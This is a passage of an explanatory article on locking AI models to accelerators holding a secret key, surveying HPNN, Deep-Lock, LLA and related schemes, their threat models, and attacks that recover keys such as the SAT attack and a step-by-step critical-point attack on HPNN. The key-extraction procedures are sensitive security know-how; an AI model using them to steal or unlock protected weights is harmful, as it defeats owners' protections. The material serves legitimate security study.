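# Locking Generative AI Models to Accelerators That Hold a Secret Key

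## What does it mean to lock a model to an accelerator?

Locking a generative AI model to an accelerator is a way to protect the model against copying. The owner alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model works properly only on a chip that holds a secret key. Anyone may then download and share the altered weights. This *locked model* behaves as the original did on a *licensed accelerator*, an AI chip with the right key, but gives poor or useless answers on an ordinary chip.

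In 2008, chip designers proposed adding secret keys to circuits to stop factories from pirating their designs. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks, and *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended it to large language models. *LLA*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes its scheme, also called LLA, as the first complete method for locking large generative models.

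### Running a model on someone else's machine

Training a large model takes months of engineering, a great deal of data and millions of dollars of computing, but the result is a set of files that can be copied almost for free. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor who obtains the files can serve the model at negligible marginal cost.

A model's owner is safest keeping the files on its own servers and selling answers over the internet. Some customers cannot accept this because law or regulation requires them to keep certain data on their own premises, and they want to run the model there instead. In December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could for the first time run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. OpenAI's models are becoming available by the same route, according to Business Quarter's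 *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer supplies only the space and the power, while Amazon installs and operates the machines, so the model's owner relies on an operator it trusts. Amazon says that it meets security requirements set by Anthropic.

Even without such customers, owners seldom control all the hardware. According to Jain and colleagues, a company that rents accelerators from a cloud provider usually controls the software but not the physical machines. This matters less during training, when the weights keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model serves customers, the weights are fixed and stay in the memory of many rented chips for long periods. Stealing them doesn't require breaking into the software, either. Hermes, an attack that Jain and colleagues cite, rebuilt a neural network without loss using only the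 traffic intercepted between a computer's processor and its graphics chip.

Model locking addresses these problems without keeping the weights secret. Li and colleagues assume that cloud companies, network operators and users will all see the weights, and they want an owner to be able to send a model through a public channel anyway.

Watermarking hides a recognisable mark in a model's weights or output, so that after a theft the owner can show the stolen model is its own. It does not stop the thief from running the model, as a lock is meant to do. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, finds preventive safeguards such as locks much less developed than methods for verifying ownership after a theft.

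### Inside a transformer and an accelerator

A large language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The usual design, the decoder-only transformer, passes these vectors through a stack of *blocks*. In each block, a self-attention module mixes information between tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* (FFN) processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token. After the last block, the model computes *logits*, raw scores for every possible next token, and converts them into probabilities.

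The FFN is the part that LLA locks, so it needs a closer look. It works in three steps. The up-projection multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix and so expands it. In Minitron 4B, one of the four models on which Li and colleagues tested their lock, a vector of 3,072 numbers becomes one of 9,216. Next, the activation passes each of these numbers through a simple non-linear function. The down-projection then multiplies the expanded vector by a second matrix, which brings it back to 3,072 numbers. If X holds the token vectors, one to a row, and σ is the activation function, the whole module is

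Y = σ(X W_up) W_down.

Each of the 9,216 intermediate positions is a *neuron*, and the number there for a given token is the neuron's value. The two matrices of one such FFN hold about 57 million weights. Some models have a third matrix, the gate, alongside the up-projection, and multiply the two outputs number by number before the down-projection.

Each neuron's value must be multiplied by that neuron's own row of W_down. Suppose an FFN has two neurons, with values 5 and 0 for some token and rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The output is 5 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) = (5, 0). If the values are swapped but the rows stay in place, the output becomes 0 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 3) = (0, 15), which is wrong in both entries, and the error carries into every later block. LLA uses this effect to lock the model. The owner rearranges the rows of W_down in a secret order and publishes the result. A chip with the key puts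 the neuron values into the matching order before the multiplication, while a chip without it multiplies values by the wrong rows.

Almost all the arithmetic here is matrix multiplication, and an *AI accelerator* is a chip that specialises in it. Many accelerators are built around a *systolic array*, a grid of small processing elements. In each clock cycle, every element multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, so a 128-by-128 grid can do 16,384 multiplications per cycle. Model matrices are usually larger than the grid, so the chip works through them in tiles.

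Array designs differ in which values stay in the grid. In a *weight-stationary* array, a tile of the weight matrix stays in place while the inputs and partial sums stream through. In an *output-stationary* array, the partial sums stay in place while the inputs and weights stream through. In both designs, the results leave the array along parallel lanes, and LLA adds a small circuit across those lanes that reorders the values according to the key.

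### From locked circuits to locked models

Locking a model to an accelerator relies on *logic locking*, a technique originally meant to protect chips from the factories that make them. A company that designs a chip often sends the design to an outside manufacturer, called a foundry. The foundry can then copy the design, or make extra chips and sell them itself.

*EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits", offered a remedy. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) credits EPIC's designers, Roy and colleagues, with introducing logic locking. A digital circuit consists of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. To lock the circuit, a chip designer inserts an XOR gate into a wire between two gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. One input is the original wire, and the other is a bit of the key. When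 the key bit is 0, the wire's value passes through unchanged. When the key bit is 1, the XOR gate flips the value, and the gates further along compute with the wrong value.

If the designer used only XOR gates, the right key would be all zeros and nobody would need to search for it. EPIC therefore mixes in a second kind of key gate, an XOR followed by an inverter, for which the right bit is 1. This was supposed to hide the key because an attacker who finds an inverter beside an XOR gate has to guess whether it belongs to the key gate or to the original circuit (Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues, 2021, *Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks*). With n key gates there are 2ⁿ possible keys. When the finished chips come back from the foundry, the designer loads the key into the memory of each one it means to sell, so any extra chips the foundry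 made for itself stay useless.

Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, reduce the basic requirement to one line. A locking scheme takes a circuit C and returns a locked circuit L together with a key K, such that

L(K, X) = C(X) for every input X.

The equation guarantees that the paying customer gets a working product, but it doesn't prevent anyone else from getting one, because a scheme in which every key worked would also satisfy it. The security of a lock therefore needs a separate definition. Beerel and colleagues found that most earlier definitions were either impossible or trivial to satisfy.

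Model locking applies the same equation to neural networks. C is now the original network, X is a prompt, and L is the network with altered weights; the chip supplies K while it computes. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with their Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which they trained as a function of a secret key and intended for publication on a public model-sharing platform. Only a user whose device has the key on-chip can run such a network as intended. LLA starts from a model that is already trained, so the owner doesn't have to train it again.

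Locking a model requires trusting different parties than locking a circuit does. Logic locking protects a circuit design, mainly from the foundry that manufactures it. Model locking uses the chip to protect the model's weights, so the owner must be able to trust whoever makes the chips and puts the keys into them, at least not to leak the keys. Li and colleagues do not count the chip maker among their possible attackers.

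"Model locking" also has looser meanings. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* uses the term for any scheme that ties a model's quality to a secret, including one that unlocks the model with the right prompt and needs no special chip. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses it for changing a model so that it is harder for others to fine-tune, or train further for their own purposes. Such a model still works on any hardware, unlike one locked with HPNN or LLA.

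### What the attacker has and lacks

Whether a lock is secure depends on what one supposes the attacker can do, and Li and colleagues set this out in some detail. Their attacker may be a coalition of dishonest users, cloud providers and network providers. It has

- the model's architecture and all the published weights, in their locked form;
- access to an *oracle*, a working copy of the model that it can query but not look inside, either through a cloud service or on an activated chip;
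- a small portion of the data on which the owner trained the model.

The attacker cannot read or probe the secret key in the chip, and cannot run an unauthorised model on the chip. The attacker tries to find the key or to get the model working again without it.

Most of these assumptions come from circuit locking. *ObfusLock* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which shares four of LLA's six authors, makes similar ones: the attacker has the locked circuit design and a working chip bought on the open market, but cannot read the key, which is kept in tamper-proof memory. LLA adds the training data and the ban on unauthorised models. The ban has no counterpart for an ordinary circuit, because a fixed circuit does only one thing.

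The lock's security depends heavily on that ban, because an accelerator multiplies whatever matrices its user loads. If an attacker could load its own matrices and have the chip apply the key to them, it could send sixteen different numbers through a part of the lock that shuffles sixteen lanes and read the secret arrangement from the order in which they came out. In the self-hosting case, the customer has the chip in its own building, so something on the chip has to prevent this. LLA assumes that the attack does not happen and includes no mechanism for telling authorised models from others.

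It is also a strong assumption that the key cannot be read. Li and colleagues list several existing ways to store a key, such as tamper-proof memory or a physical unclonable function (a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing differences). But Sisejkovic and colleagues cite published work in which researchers extracted keys from working chips by probing them or inducing faults, despite protected memory.

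The threat model also places no limit on the attacker's computing power. A cloud provider in the coalition could have an enormous amount of it, so a lock that holds for two hours against one graphics card may not hold against the attacker in the threat model.

Attacks on the key fall into two classes according to whether the attacker uses the oracle. In an *oracle-guided attack*, the attacker sends the same inputs to the oracle and the locked model, compares the outputs, and adjusts its guess at the key until they agree. Li and colleagues let the attacker see the oracle's logits. This assumption favors the attacker, because logits reveal much more about a model than the finished text does, and a cloud service can decline to return them. In an *oracle-less attack*, the attacker has only the locked model and some data. It searches for a key under which the model predicts the data well, much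 as one would train a model.

For circuits, Sisejkovic and colleagues regard the oracle-guided case as realistic when a chip sells in large numbers, because the attacker can buy one. The oracle-less case fits a chip made in small numbers for a confidential purpose, such as a security-critical system. The same reasoning applies to models. If anyone can pay to query a commercial model, an attacker can use it as an oracle, so its owner has to plan for oracle-guided attacks. An attacker who intercepts the weights of a model that runs only inside one closed government network would have no oracle.

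According to its abstract, LLA defends against model theft, model corruption and information leakage. Theft means using or distributing the model without the owner's permission. Corruption covers tampering, such as adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a compromised copy of the model give outputs the attacker chose. The paper does not define information leakage as a threat, and elsewhere uses the phrase for clues about the lock that might leak through the weights. In the threat model, the attacker has only two purposes, unauthorised use and a "white-box attack", which exploits full knowledge of a model's weights. Theft is the only one of the three threats that the rest of the design plainly addresses.

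### What a lock must achieve

Li and colleagues set four requirements for a lock. It must be effective, meaning that a wrong key substantially degrades the model. It must be robust, meaning that an attacker cannot work out the key or get around it. It should need few key bits and add negligible computation, power and chip area. It should also fit ordinary AI hardware, with little change to the chip or to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip.

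The first of these is harder to achieve in a large language model than in a circuit, where a single wrong bit can ruin the result. Large language models tolerate far more errors, and scrambling a few neurons at random may hardly degrade them. If a model still works well without the key, the lock is worthless, however well the key is hidden.

A second difficulty is that models tolerate small errors, so a nearly correct key may be good enough. Researchers on circuits distinguish security against exact reconstruction from security against approximate reconstruction, in which the copy differs from the original on a small fraction of inputs. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that the approximate standard is stricter. It is also the one that matters commercially for language models, because a thief needs only a model worth using, not one that matches the original on every prompt. For the same reason,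 the share of the key that an attacker recovers is an imperfect measure of success. If a wrong key does most of its damage through a handful of neurons, an attacker who places those correctly has succeeded, even if most of the key is still wrong. An attacker might also ignore the key and repair the weights directly.

The need for low overhead rules out some solutions. An owner could encrypt all the weights, or run the sensitive parts of the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Li and colleagues accept that these methods are highly secure but reject them because they require too much computation or hardware. Locking is meant to add less overhead than these methods, and it has to be judged with that aim in mind.

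Igor Markov, one of the designers of EPIC, said in Machine Design's *Unique Locks on Microchips Could Reduce Hardware Piracy* that somebody with a hundred million dollars could take a protected chip apart and reverse-engineer it. But pirates copy chips to avoid such costs, so the designers only needed to make forgery more expensive than a licence. By that standard, a model lock is robust enough if breaking it costs more than a licence, or more than training a comparable model from scratch. A more valuable model needs a stronger lock, because the more its owner has spent on training, the more a thief can afford to spend on breaking the lock.

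Circuit locks have a poor record against determined attackers. Beerel and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which designers claimed that a scheme was secure, others broke it, and a repaired version followed. They list ten schemes that appeared after the SAT attack, an automated search for the key that defeated the early locks. By 2022, five of the ten had a published attack, including SRCLock, which was designed to withstand the SAT attack but was broken by a close variant of it. The other five had none, but Beerel and colleagues warn against calling a scheme secure merely because nobody has yet published a way to break it.

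## How did the first hardware-locked neural networks work?

The first locked neural networks were image classifiers, which pick one label for a picture from a fixed list. HPNN, from 2020, used the key during training. Most of its successors locked the network after training, and some derived the key from physical quirks of the chip rather than storing it.

### HPNN: training around the key

A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's *pre-activation value*. The usual activation function, ReLU, leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation value contributes nothing to the next layer. Reversing the value's sign can therefore switch the neuron on or off, and HPNN uses this to lock the network.

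Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, set out the procedure in 2024, in a paper that also showed how to recover the key by querying a working chip. The owner selects a small subset of neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, and assigns each of them a key bit K. For a protected neuron with weights A, bias b and inputs x, the network replaces the plain sum A x + b with

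z = (−1)^K (A x + b), where K is 0 or 1.

A protected neuron's sum changes sign if its key bit K is 1 and stays the same if K is 0. The owner chooses the key before training and keeps it fixed while training adjusts the weights and biases, so the finished network works properly only with those signs reversed. The owner then publishes the weights. The licensed accelerator stores the key, and at run time a *flipping unit* reverses the sign of each protected neuron whose key bit is 1.

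Suppose a network has two protected neurons and the owner trained it with the key (1, 0). For one picture of a cat, the neurons' plain sums are −4 and 3. The network doubles the first neuron's output, subtracts the second's, and labels the picture "cat" if the score is above zero.

| Key on the chip | First neuron's output | Second neuron's output | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the right key | 4 | 3 | 5 | cat |
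| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | −3 | not a cat |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | not a cat |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 8 | cat |

An ordinary chip has no flipping units, so it behaves as if the key were (0, 0). The key (1, 1) is also wrong, but it happens to give the right answer for this picture. A real lock relies on many such errors building up across the layers.

Chakraborty and colleagues found in their experiments that unauthorised use reduced accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17%, depending on the network and dataset. With ten possible labels, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a network that starts at 90% accuracy and loses 80 points is no better than guessing.

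A thief who has some training data can ignore the key and train the published weights further on an ordinary chip. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that HPNN withstood this fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' summary of the result, fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computing than training a network from scratch. The thief could still get a usable classifier, however. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) cites the HPNN paper's figures for a thief with a tenth of the training data: 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly higher than the 77.78% that Alam and colleagues' own unlocked network reached, although their network may simply have been weaker.

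### Locking a finished network

Alam and colleagues designed Deep-Lock to protect a network without changing its structure or training. It encrypts every parameter of a trained network. The owner picks one master key, and a *key schedule*, a fixed procedure for deriving many keys from one, produces a separate key for each parameter. Deep-Lock then XORs the parameter's bits with that key and passes them through a *substitution box*, or S-box, a table that replaces each byte with another. The experiments used the S-box and key schedule from AES, the standard cipher.

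For example, if a weight contains the byte 00010010 and the matching key byte is 01000001, their XOR is 01010011. The AES table replaces this with 11101101, which the owner publishes. To recover the original byte, the device looks up 11101101 in the reverse table and XORs the result with the key byte. Anyone can undo the lookup because the table is public, so the secrecy of the weight depends entirely on the derived key.

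The device needs to store only the master key. It derives the other keys and decrypts the parameters again for every query. Alam and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software licensing, in which a program checks a product key and then runs freely. Pirates can remove that check or copy the unlocked program from memory. Deep-Lock has no separate check to remove, and its designers say it never leaves an unlocked model in memory.

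All three of their test networks kept their full accuracy with the right key, but accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, when averaged over 100 random wrong keys. Fine-tuning the locked networks with a tenth of the training data did not raise accuracy above guessing, apparently a much better result than HPNN's. This shows that the locked weights are useless as a starting point, but a thief with that much data could discard them and train a new network, which would almost certainly beat guessing. An extended version, NN-Lock, followed in 2022.

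Deep-Lock has to decrypt every weight, which noticeably slowed the largest test network when it ran in software. In *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) designed a lock for the accelerators in mobile phones that requires less computation. It moves some weights to the wrong places but leaves their values unchanged. Their networks were convolutional, which means each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture to detect patterns. After ordinary training, the owner lists pairs of filters, or of rows or columns within filters, and generates a random key with one bit per pair. The owner then swaps each pair whose bit is 1. The list can be public because only the key shows which pairs the owner swapped.

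The key goes into a register on the phone's accelerator. Such chips already have a unit that fetches weights from memory and decompresses or reorders them. Goldstein and colleagues proposed that this unit also reverse the swaps before the weights reach the multipliers. Giving each customer a copy with a different key then requires only a new set of swaps.

The swaps did less damage than HPNN or Deep-Lock. Swapping filters with a 32-bit key lowered accuracy by 21.68% for AlexNet, 16.96% for ResNet18 and 61.64% for ResNet50, three well-known image networks. Swapping rows or columns had almost no effect with keys of up to 64 bits. Goldstein and colleagues saw some advantage in mild damage, because a thief might not realise that the network was locked. A badly damaged classifier chooses some labels far too often, which reveals that something is wrong. They therefore tested a hybrid with 20 filter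 swaps and 108 row swaps, which kept the mix of labels closer to normal and lowered accuracy by 31.47% for ResNet18 and 17.73% for AlexNet.

The hybrid held up poorly when Goldstein and colleagues attacked it. One attack changed a random key one bit at a time and kept every change that improved accuracy, which left ResNet18 at most 8.8% below its original accuracy. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best keys found so far, brought AlexNet to within about 4% of its original accuracy. The researchers concluded that such searches would not uncover the key, but a thief who gets that close to the original accuracy doesn't need the exact key. However, they let the attacker measure accuracy on the whole validation set, far more data than they expected a real thief to have, and the version that swapped only filters resisted better.

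### Taking the key from the device

All of these schemes need someone to deliver a key to the chip, which must store it securely. A physical unclonable function avoids storing the key. It takes an input, called the *challenge*, and produces a response that differs even between chips of the same design.

*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used a circuit in which slight differences in signal delay determine whether each response bit is 0 or 1. The model's owner derives a key from one device's response to an input, called a challenge, and encrypts the model with it by rearranging the weights and changing their values. The owner then sends the encrypted model and the challenge to the device, which feeds the challenge to its own circuit, regenerates the key and decrypts the weights. On any other device, the same challenge gives a different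 response, so decryption fails.

Temperature and voltage also affect the delays, so even the right device may get a few bits of the key wrong, which makes the key useless. Pan and colleagues added an error-correcting code and spread the bits out so that a burst of neighbouring errors would become scattered single errors that the code could repair. Because the model is bound to one device, every device also needs its own encrypted copy, whereas HPNN's owner can publish one file for all customers with the same key.

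*RBNN* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combined a device secret with training. It trained one set of binary weights, each of which takes only two values, to do several unrelated tasks depending on the order of the weights. A key seeds a random-number generator, which determines the order in every layer. One network learned as many as seven tasks, six with images and one with sound, and lost at most about 1% of accuracy on each. To unlock a task, a customer needs both a user key and a device key, which comes from the pattern in the chip's memory cells at power-up. The scheme saves memory on small devices, but like HPNN, it requires the owner to choose the keys before training.

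Industry has also tried device keys. SCCH's *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024) describes using keys extracted from production machines' hardware to encrypt the models that control those machines. This is meant to stop a competitor from running a copied model on a cloned machine.

### Soft and hard locks on existing chips

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, studied how well an owner could lock a model using only existing differences between commercial chips, without a special locking circuit. They assumed that the thief has the locked model but not the authorised hardware, which is a much weaker attacker than one with a working chip to query. They call a lock that makes the model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware a *soft lock*, and one that reduces it to guessing a *hard lock*.

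One soft lock exploits pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero so that chips with the right circuits can skip them. The owner fine-tunes the model to work at one level of pruning, p₁, and fail at another, p₂, by minimising

L(p₁) + λ (ε − L(p₂))².

L(p) is the model's loss, a measure of its error, at pruning level p. The second term pushes the loss at p₂ towards a high target ε, and λ sets how much that term counts. Clifford and colleagues set ε to 5, about twice the loss of blind guessing among ten labels. A ResNet18 locked this way kept 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the authorised level and lost 83 percentage points when they pruned a quarter of its weights.

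A similar lock makes the model fail when its weights are converted to an unauthorised number format. It worked between 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, where ResNet18 lost 62 points of accuracy in the unauthorised format. It failed between two 8-bit formats, where the locked model reached only 47% accuracy even in the authorised format and just six points less in the unauthorised one.

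Retraining removed some of the soft locks. For a lock against pruning half the weights, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy on image tasks, although locks against lighter pruning held up better. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights recovered much of the performance. A thief can also imitate the missing hardware features in software. This roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model, but such a slowdown does little to prevent theft.

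For the hard locks, Clifford and colleagues encrypted or shuffled the weights with a key derived from a *fingerprint* of the hardware. The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip takes to do a series of additions. They wrote it as five hexadecimal digits, so it has at most 20 bits of entropy, or about a million possible values. On their small test model, trying one value took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on how they transformed the weights. Trying them all would take between 4 and 33 days on one processor, and much less if the attacker split the work among many.

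An attacker may not even need to guess. Two different Nvidia products built on the same chip, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave exactly the same fingerprint, so anyone who can run a program on either can measure it. The finite-precision fingerprint, which comes from the rounding errors a chip makes in a fixed series of calculations, has the same weakness, because chips of the same model gave the same result if they ran the same software version. A software update could also change the result.

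Their strongest fingerprint is a physical unclonable function, again based on the state of memory cells at power-up. It provides more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but Clifford and colleagues estimated that about 5% of readings contain errors, so it needs error correction.

Clifford and colleagues also tried to make each wrong key take longer to reject. With ordinary encryption, a thief who decrypts the weights with the wrong key gets evenly spread bytes. Real weights cluster around zero, so the thief can reject the key without running the model. The researchers transformed the weights before encryption so that a wrong key also yields plausible-looking weights. The thief then has to run the model to check each guess, which takes longer as models grow.

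Clifford and colleagues write that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They meant the locks to complement established protections such as trusted execution environments.

### What was missing for generative models

In the LLA paper, Li and colleagues call HPNN and NN-Lock highly efficient and robust, although four of them had already broken HPNN. They also name two shortcomings. The schemes were for classifiers, and wrong keys do much less harm to large generative models. It was also unclear how a general AI accelerator would run the locked networks.

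An HPNN owner can give each customer a different key without retraining the network, although HPNN's published procedure includes retraining. Because (−1)^K multiplies both the weights and the bias, the owner can take a trained network and reverse the sign of every weight and bias that feeds a neuron with key bit 1. The chip's flip then cancels the change, and the network works as before. Goldstein and colleagues had objected that the owner would have to retrain every network for each customer, which would be too expensive with a large language model.

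Running the locked model was harder. An accelerator works in tiles, so each lane of its systolic array carries different neurons' values at different times. To run HPNN, the chip has to track which neuron's value is in each lane and whether to flip it. Deep-Lock must decrypt every parameter for every query. Its largest test network had 1.25 million parameters, and a language model with four billion has more than 3,000 times as many. Goldstein and colleagues planned to use the weight-fetching units of existing phone chips, but the manufacturers had not published their details, so the researchers described only the principle and simulated the swaps in software.

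Clifford and colleagues' hard locks run on ordinary graphics chips because software decrypts the weights once, as the model loads. The decrypted weights then stay in memory, where a customer who controls the authorised machine may be able to copy them.

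## How can someone with a working chip recover the key?

HPNN's designers found that retraining the published weights was a poor way to break their lock. A thief with a working chip can do better by working out the key from well-chosen queries, because every answer the chip gives depends on the key. The thief can then reverse the matching signs in the published weights and give the unlocked model to anyone. Designers of locked circuits ran into the same problem in 2015.

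### The SAT attack on locked circuits

A circuit with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try one at a time. In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) showed how to rule out many wrong keys at once. Their attack uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

The attacker writes a formula for two copies of the locked circuit that share the same input but may have different keys, then uses the solver to find an input and two keys that make the outputs differ. At least one of those keys must be wrong, so the input is called a *distinguishing input*. The attacker runs the working chip on this input and adds to the formula the condition that any remaining key must produce the same output as the chip. The attacker repeats this until the solver proves that no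 distinguishing input is left. All the remaining keys then make the circuit behave identically, and any of them unlocks it.

Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, work through a small example. The original circuit has four input bits and outputs 1 only if all four are 1. The locked version has three key bits:

y = k₀ XOR ((x₀x₁ XOR k₁) AND (x₂x₃ XNOR k₂)).

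Here x₀x₁ means x₀ AND x₁, and XNOR outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The right key is 001. For the input 1111, the formula simplifies to y = k₀ XOR ((NOT k₁) AND k₂). The working chip outputs 1, which rules out the four of the eight possible keys that give 0. Two more queries rule out the other three wrong keys.

| Input | Chip's output | Keys eliminated | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | 000, 010, 011, 101 | 001, 100, 110, 111 |
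| 1101 | 0 | 110, 111 | 001, 100 |
| 0111 | 0 | 100 | 001 |

Zhong and Guin found that the number of rounds grew roughly linearly with the length of the key, although the number of possible keys doubles with each added bit. One standard test circuit with a 192-bit key took 76 rounds. A longer key could help the attacker. Another circuit took 138 rounds with a 76-bit key but only 98 with a 77-bit key.

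Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on six published kinds of lock and decrypted 418 of 441 circuits. In *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, Subramanyan adds that the attack worked even when the lock was allowed to increase the circuit's area by half. A strong cipher would have resisted the attack, but it takes up too much of a chip to be practical for locking, so designers had invented simpler schemes.

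One response was SARLock, which Pearce (2026) explains in the university lecture *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking*. Each wrong key produces a wrong output for just one input, so each query eliminates only one key. In the tests Pearce cites, the number of queries doubled with every extra key bit, from about 1,024 at 10 bits to about 8,192 at 13. But a circuit with a wrong key is still right almost all the time, so a model lock built this way would be useless.

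The SAT attack is hard to apply to neural networks. Li and colleagues (2024) point out that a network of ReLU neurons computes with real numbers, so an attacker cannot write it as a formula of true-or-false variables. The attacker would instead need a system of linear equations in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and solving that for an entire network at once is not feasible. Since real chips use numbers of limited precision, an attacker could in principle describe every multiplication as a collection of gates. But multiplication is hard for this attack to handle, and a neural network may do millions of multiplications for each query. On a test circuit that only multiplies, Zhong and Guin's solver spent most of its time on the last step, proving that no distinguishing input was left.

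### Reading one key bit

Li and colleagues recover HPNN's key one bit at a time. Their attacker can send any input to the working chip, sees either the logits or the probabilities, and needs no training data.

HPNN reverses the sign of a protected neuron's sum when the key bit is 1. The attacker can calculate the sum, A x + b, from the published weights, but doesn't know whether the chip then reverses its sign. Reversing the sign makes no difference when the sum is zero, so the attacker can find an input where this happens, called a *critical point*, without knowing that neuron's key bit or querying the chip. To do this, the attacker picks a random straight line through the input space and calculates the neuron's sum at points along it until the sign changes between two neighbouring points, then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the zero.

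From there, the attacker moves the input slightly in a direction that changes this neuron's sum but no other sum in the same layer. ReLU passes positive values on and blocks negative ones, so the oracle's output changes on one side of the critical point and stays the same on the other. If the output changes on the side where the plain sum is positive, the chip is not flipping the sign and the key bit is 0. If it changes on the negative side, the chip is flipping the sign and the key bit is 1.

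Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron's plain sum is 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, and the second's is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The network's output is three times the first neuron's value plus the second neuron's value. The second neuron's key bit is 0, and the attacker wants the first neuron's key bit, K. The input (1, 2) is a critical point for the first neuron because 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Moving from there in the direction (1, −1) raises the first sum and leaves the second at 2.

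| Input | First neuron's plain sum | Oracle's output if K = 0 | Oracle's output if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.1, 1.9) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| (0.9, 2.1) | −0.1 | 2 | 2.3 |

The attacker doesn't need to know the second neuron's key bit. If that bit were 1, the second neuron would contribute 0 instead of 2, which would lower every output in the table by 2 but leave the change on the same side.

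### Working through the layers

The attack starts at the first hidden layer and moves towards the output. Finding a neuron's critical point requires the keys of all earlier layers, because they determine what values reach the neuron. Once the attacker has those keys, their copy of the network is correct up to that layer. The keys of later layers don't matter, because if the current layer's output doesn't change, the final output can't change either.

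A small enough movement switches no neuron in the earlier layers on or off, so that part of the network acts as a single matrix. For layer i, the attacker calculates this matrix as

Â⁽ⁱ⁾ = A⁽ⁱ⁾ M⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ Â⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾,

where A⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the layer's own weights and M⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ sets the contributions of inactive neurons to zero. For the first layer, Â is simply A. The attacker then looks for a direction v such that Â⁽ⁱ⁾ v is 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for all the others in the layer. In the example above, the rows of Â are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and v is (1, −1).

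A direction that changes one neuron while keeping the others in its layer fixed doesn't always exist. If a layer has three neurons but the network has only two inputs, keeping two of the neurons fixed usually leaves no way to change the third. The same problem arises whenever a layer is wider than the input or an earlier layer. Inactive neurons make it worse by blocking some directions, and in a randomly initialised network, about half the neurons in a layer are inactive for any given input.

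The attacker uses training to infer any key bits that they cannot read directly. They replace each unknown flip in their own copy of the model with a multiplier between −1 and 1. They then send random inputs to the oracle and train the multipliers, keeping all the weights fixed, until the copy gives similar outputs. Finally, they convert each positive multiplier to key bit 0 and any other to key bit 1.

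Learning can get some bits wrong, and one wrong bit can ruin the attack on every later layer, so the attacker checks each layer's key before going on. For each neuron in the next layer, the attacker uses the guessed key to find an input where that neuron should be at zero, the point where it switches on or off. If the key is right, the true network's output should bend there. The attacker queries the oracle at several nearby points and checks whether the outputs lie on one flat surface. A flat surface suggests that the guessed key is wrong. The key passes if the bends appear for most of the neurons. After the last hidden layer there are no more neurons to test, so the attacker compares the true network's outputs with those of the network using the guessed key.

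When a key fails the check, the attacker flips bits, starting with the least certain ones, whose multipliers ended closest to zero. The attacker tries single bits, then pairs, then larger groups, and repeats the check each time. A layer with 100 uncertain bits has 100 single flips, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so this works only if learning has left few errors.

Li and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with a correct key. The proof doesn't show that the procedure is fast, because it allows the attacker to try every possible key for a layer. It also assumes that the check is never wrong, although a key can pass with only a majority of neurons. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the attack is practical.

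### Results on four networks

Li and colleagues locked four networks with HPNN, spreading the key bits evenly over the chosen hidden layers. They then attacked the networks from a workstation with one graphics card. The multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers) and LeNet (a small convolutional network) classified handwritten digits. ResNet18 and a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 photographs. LeNet and the transformer were variants with ReLU activations.

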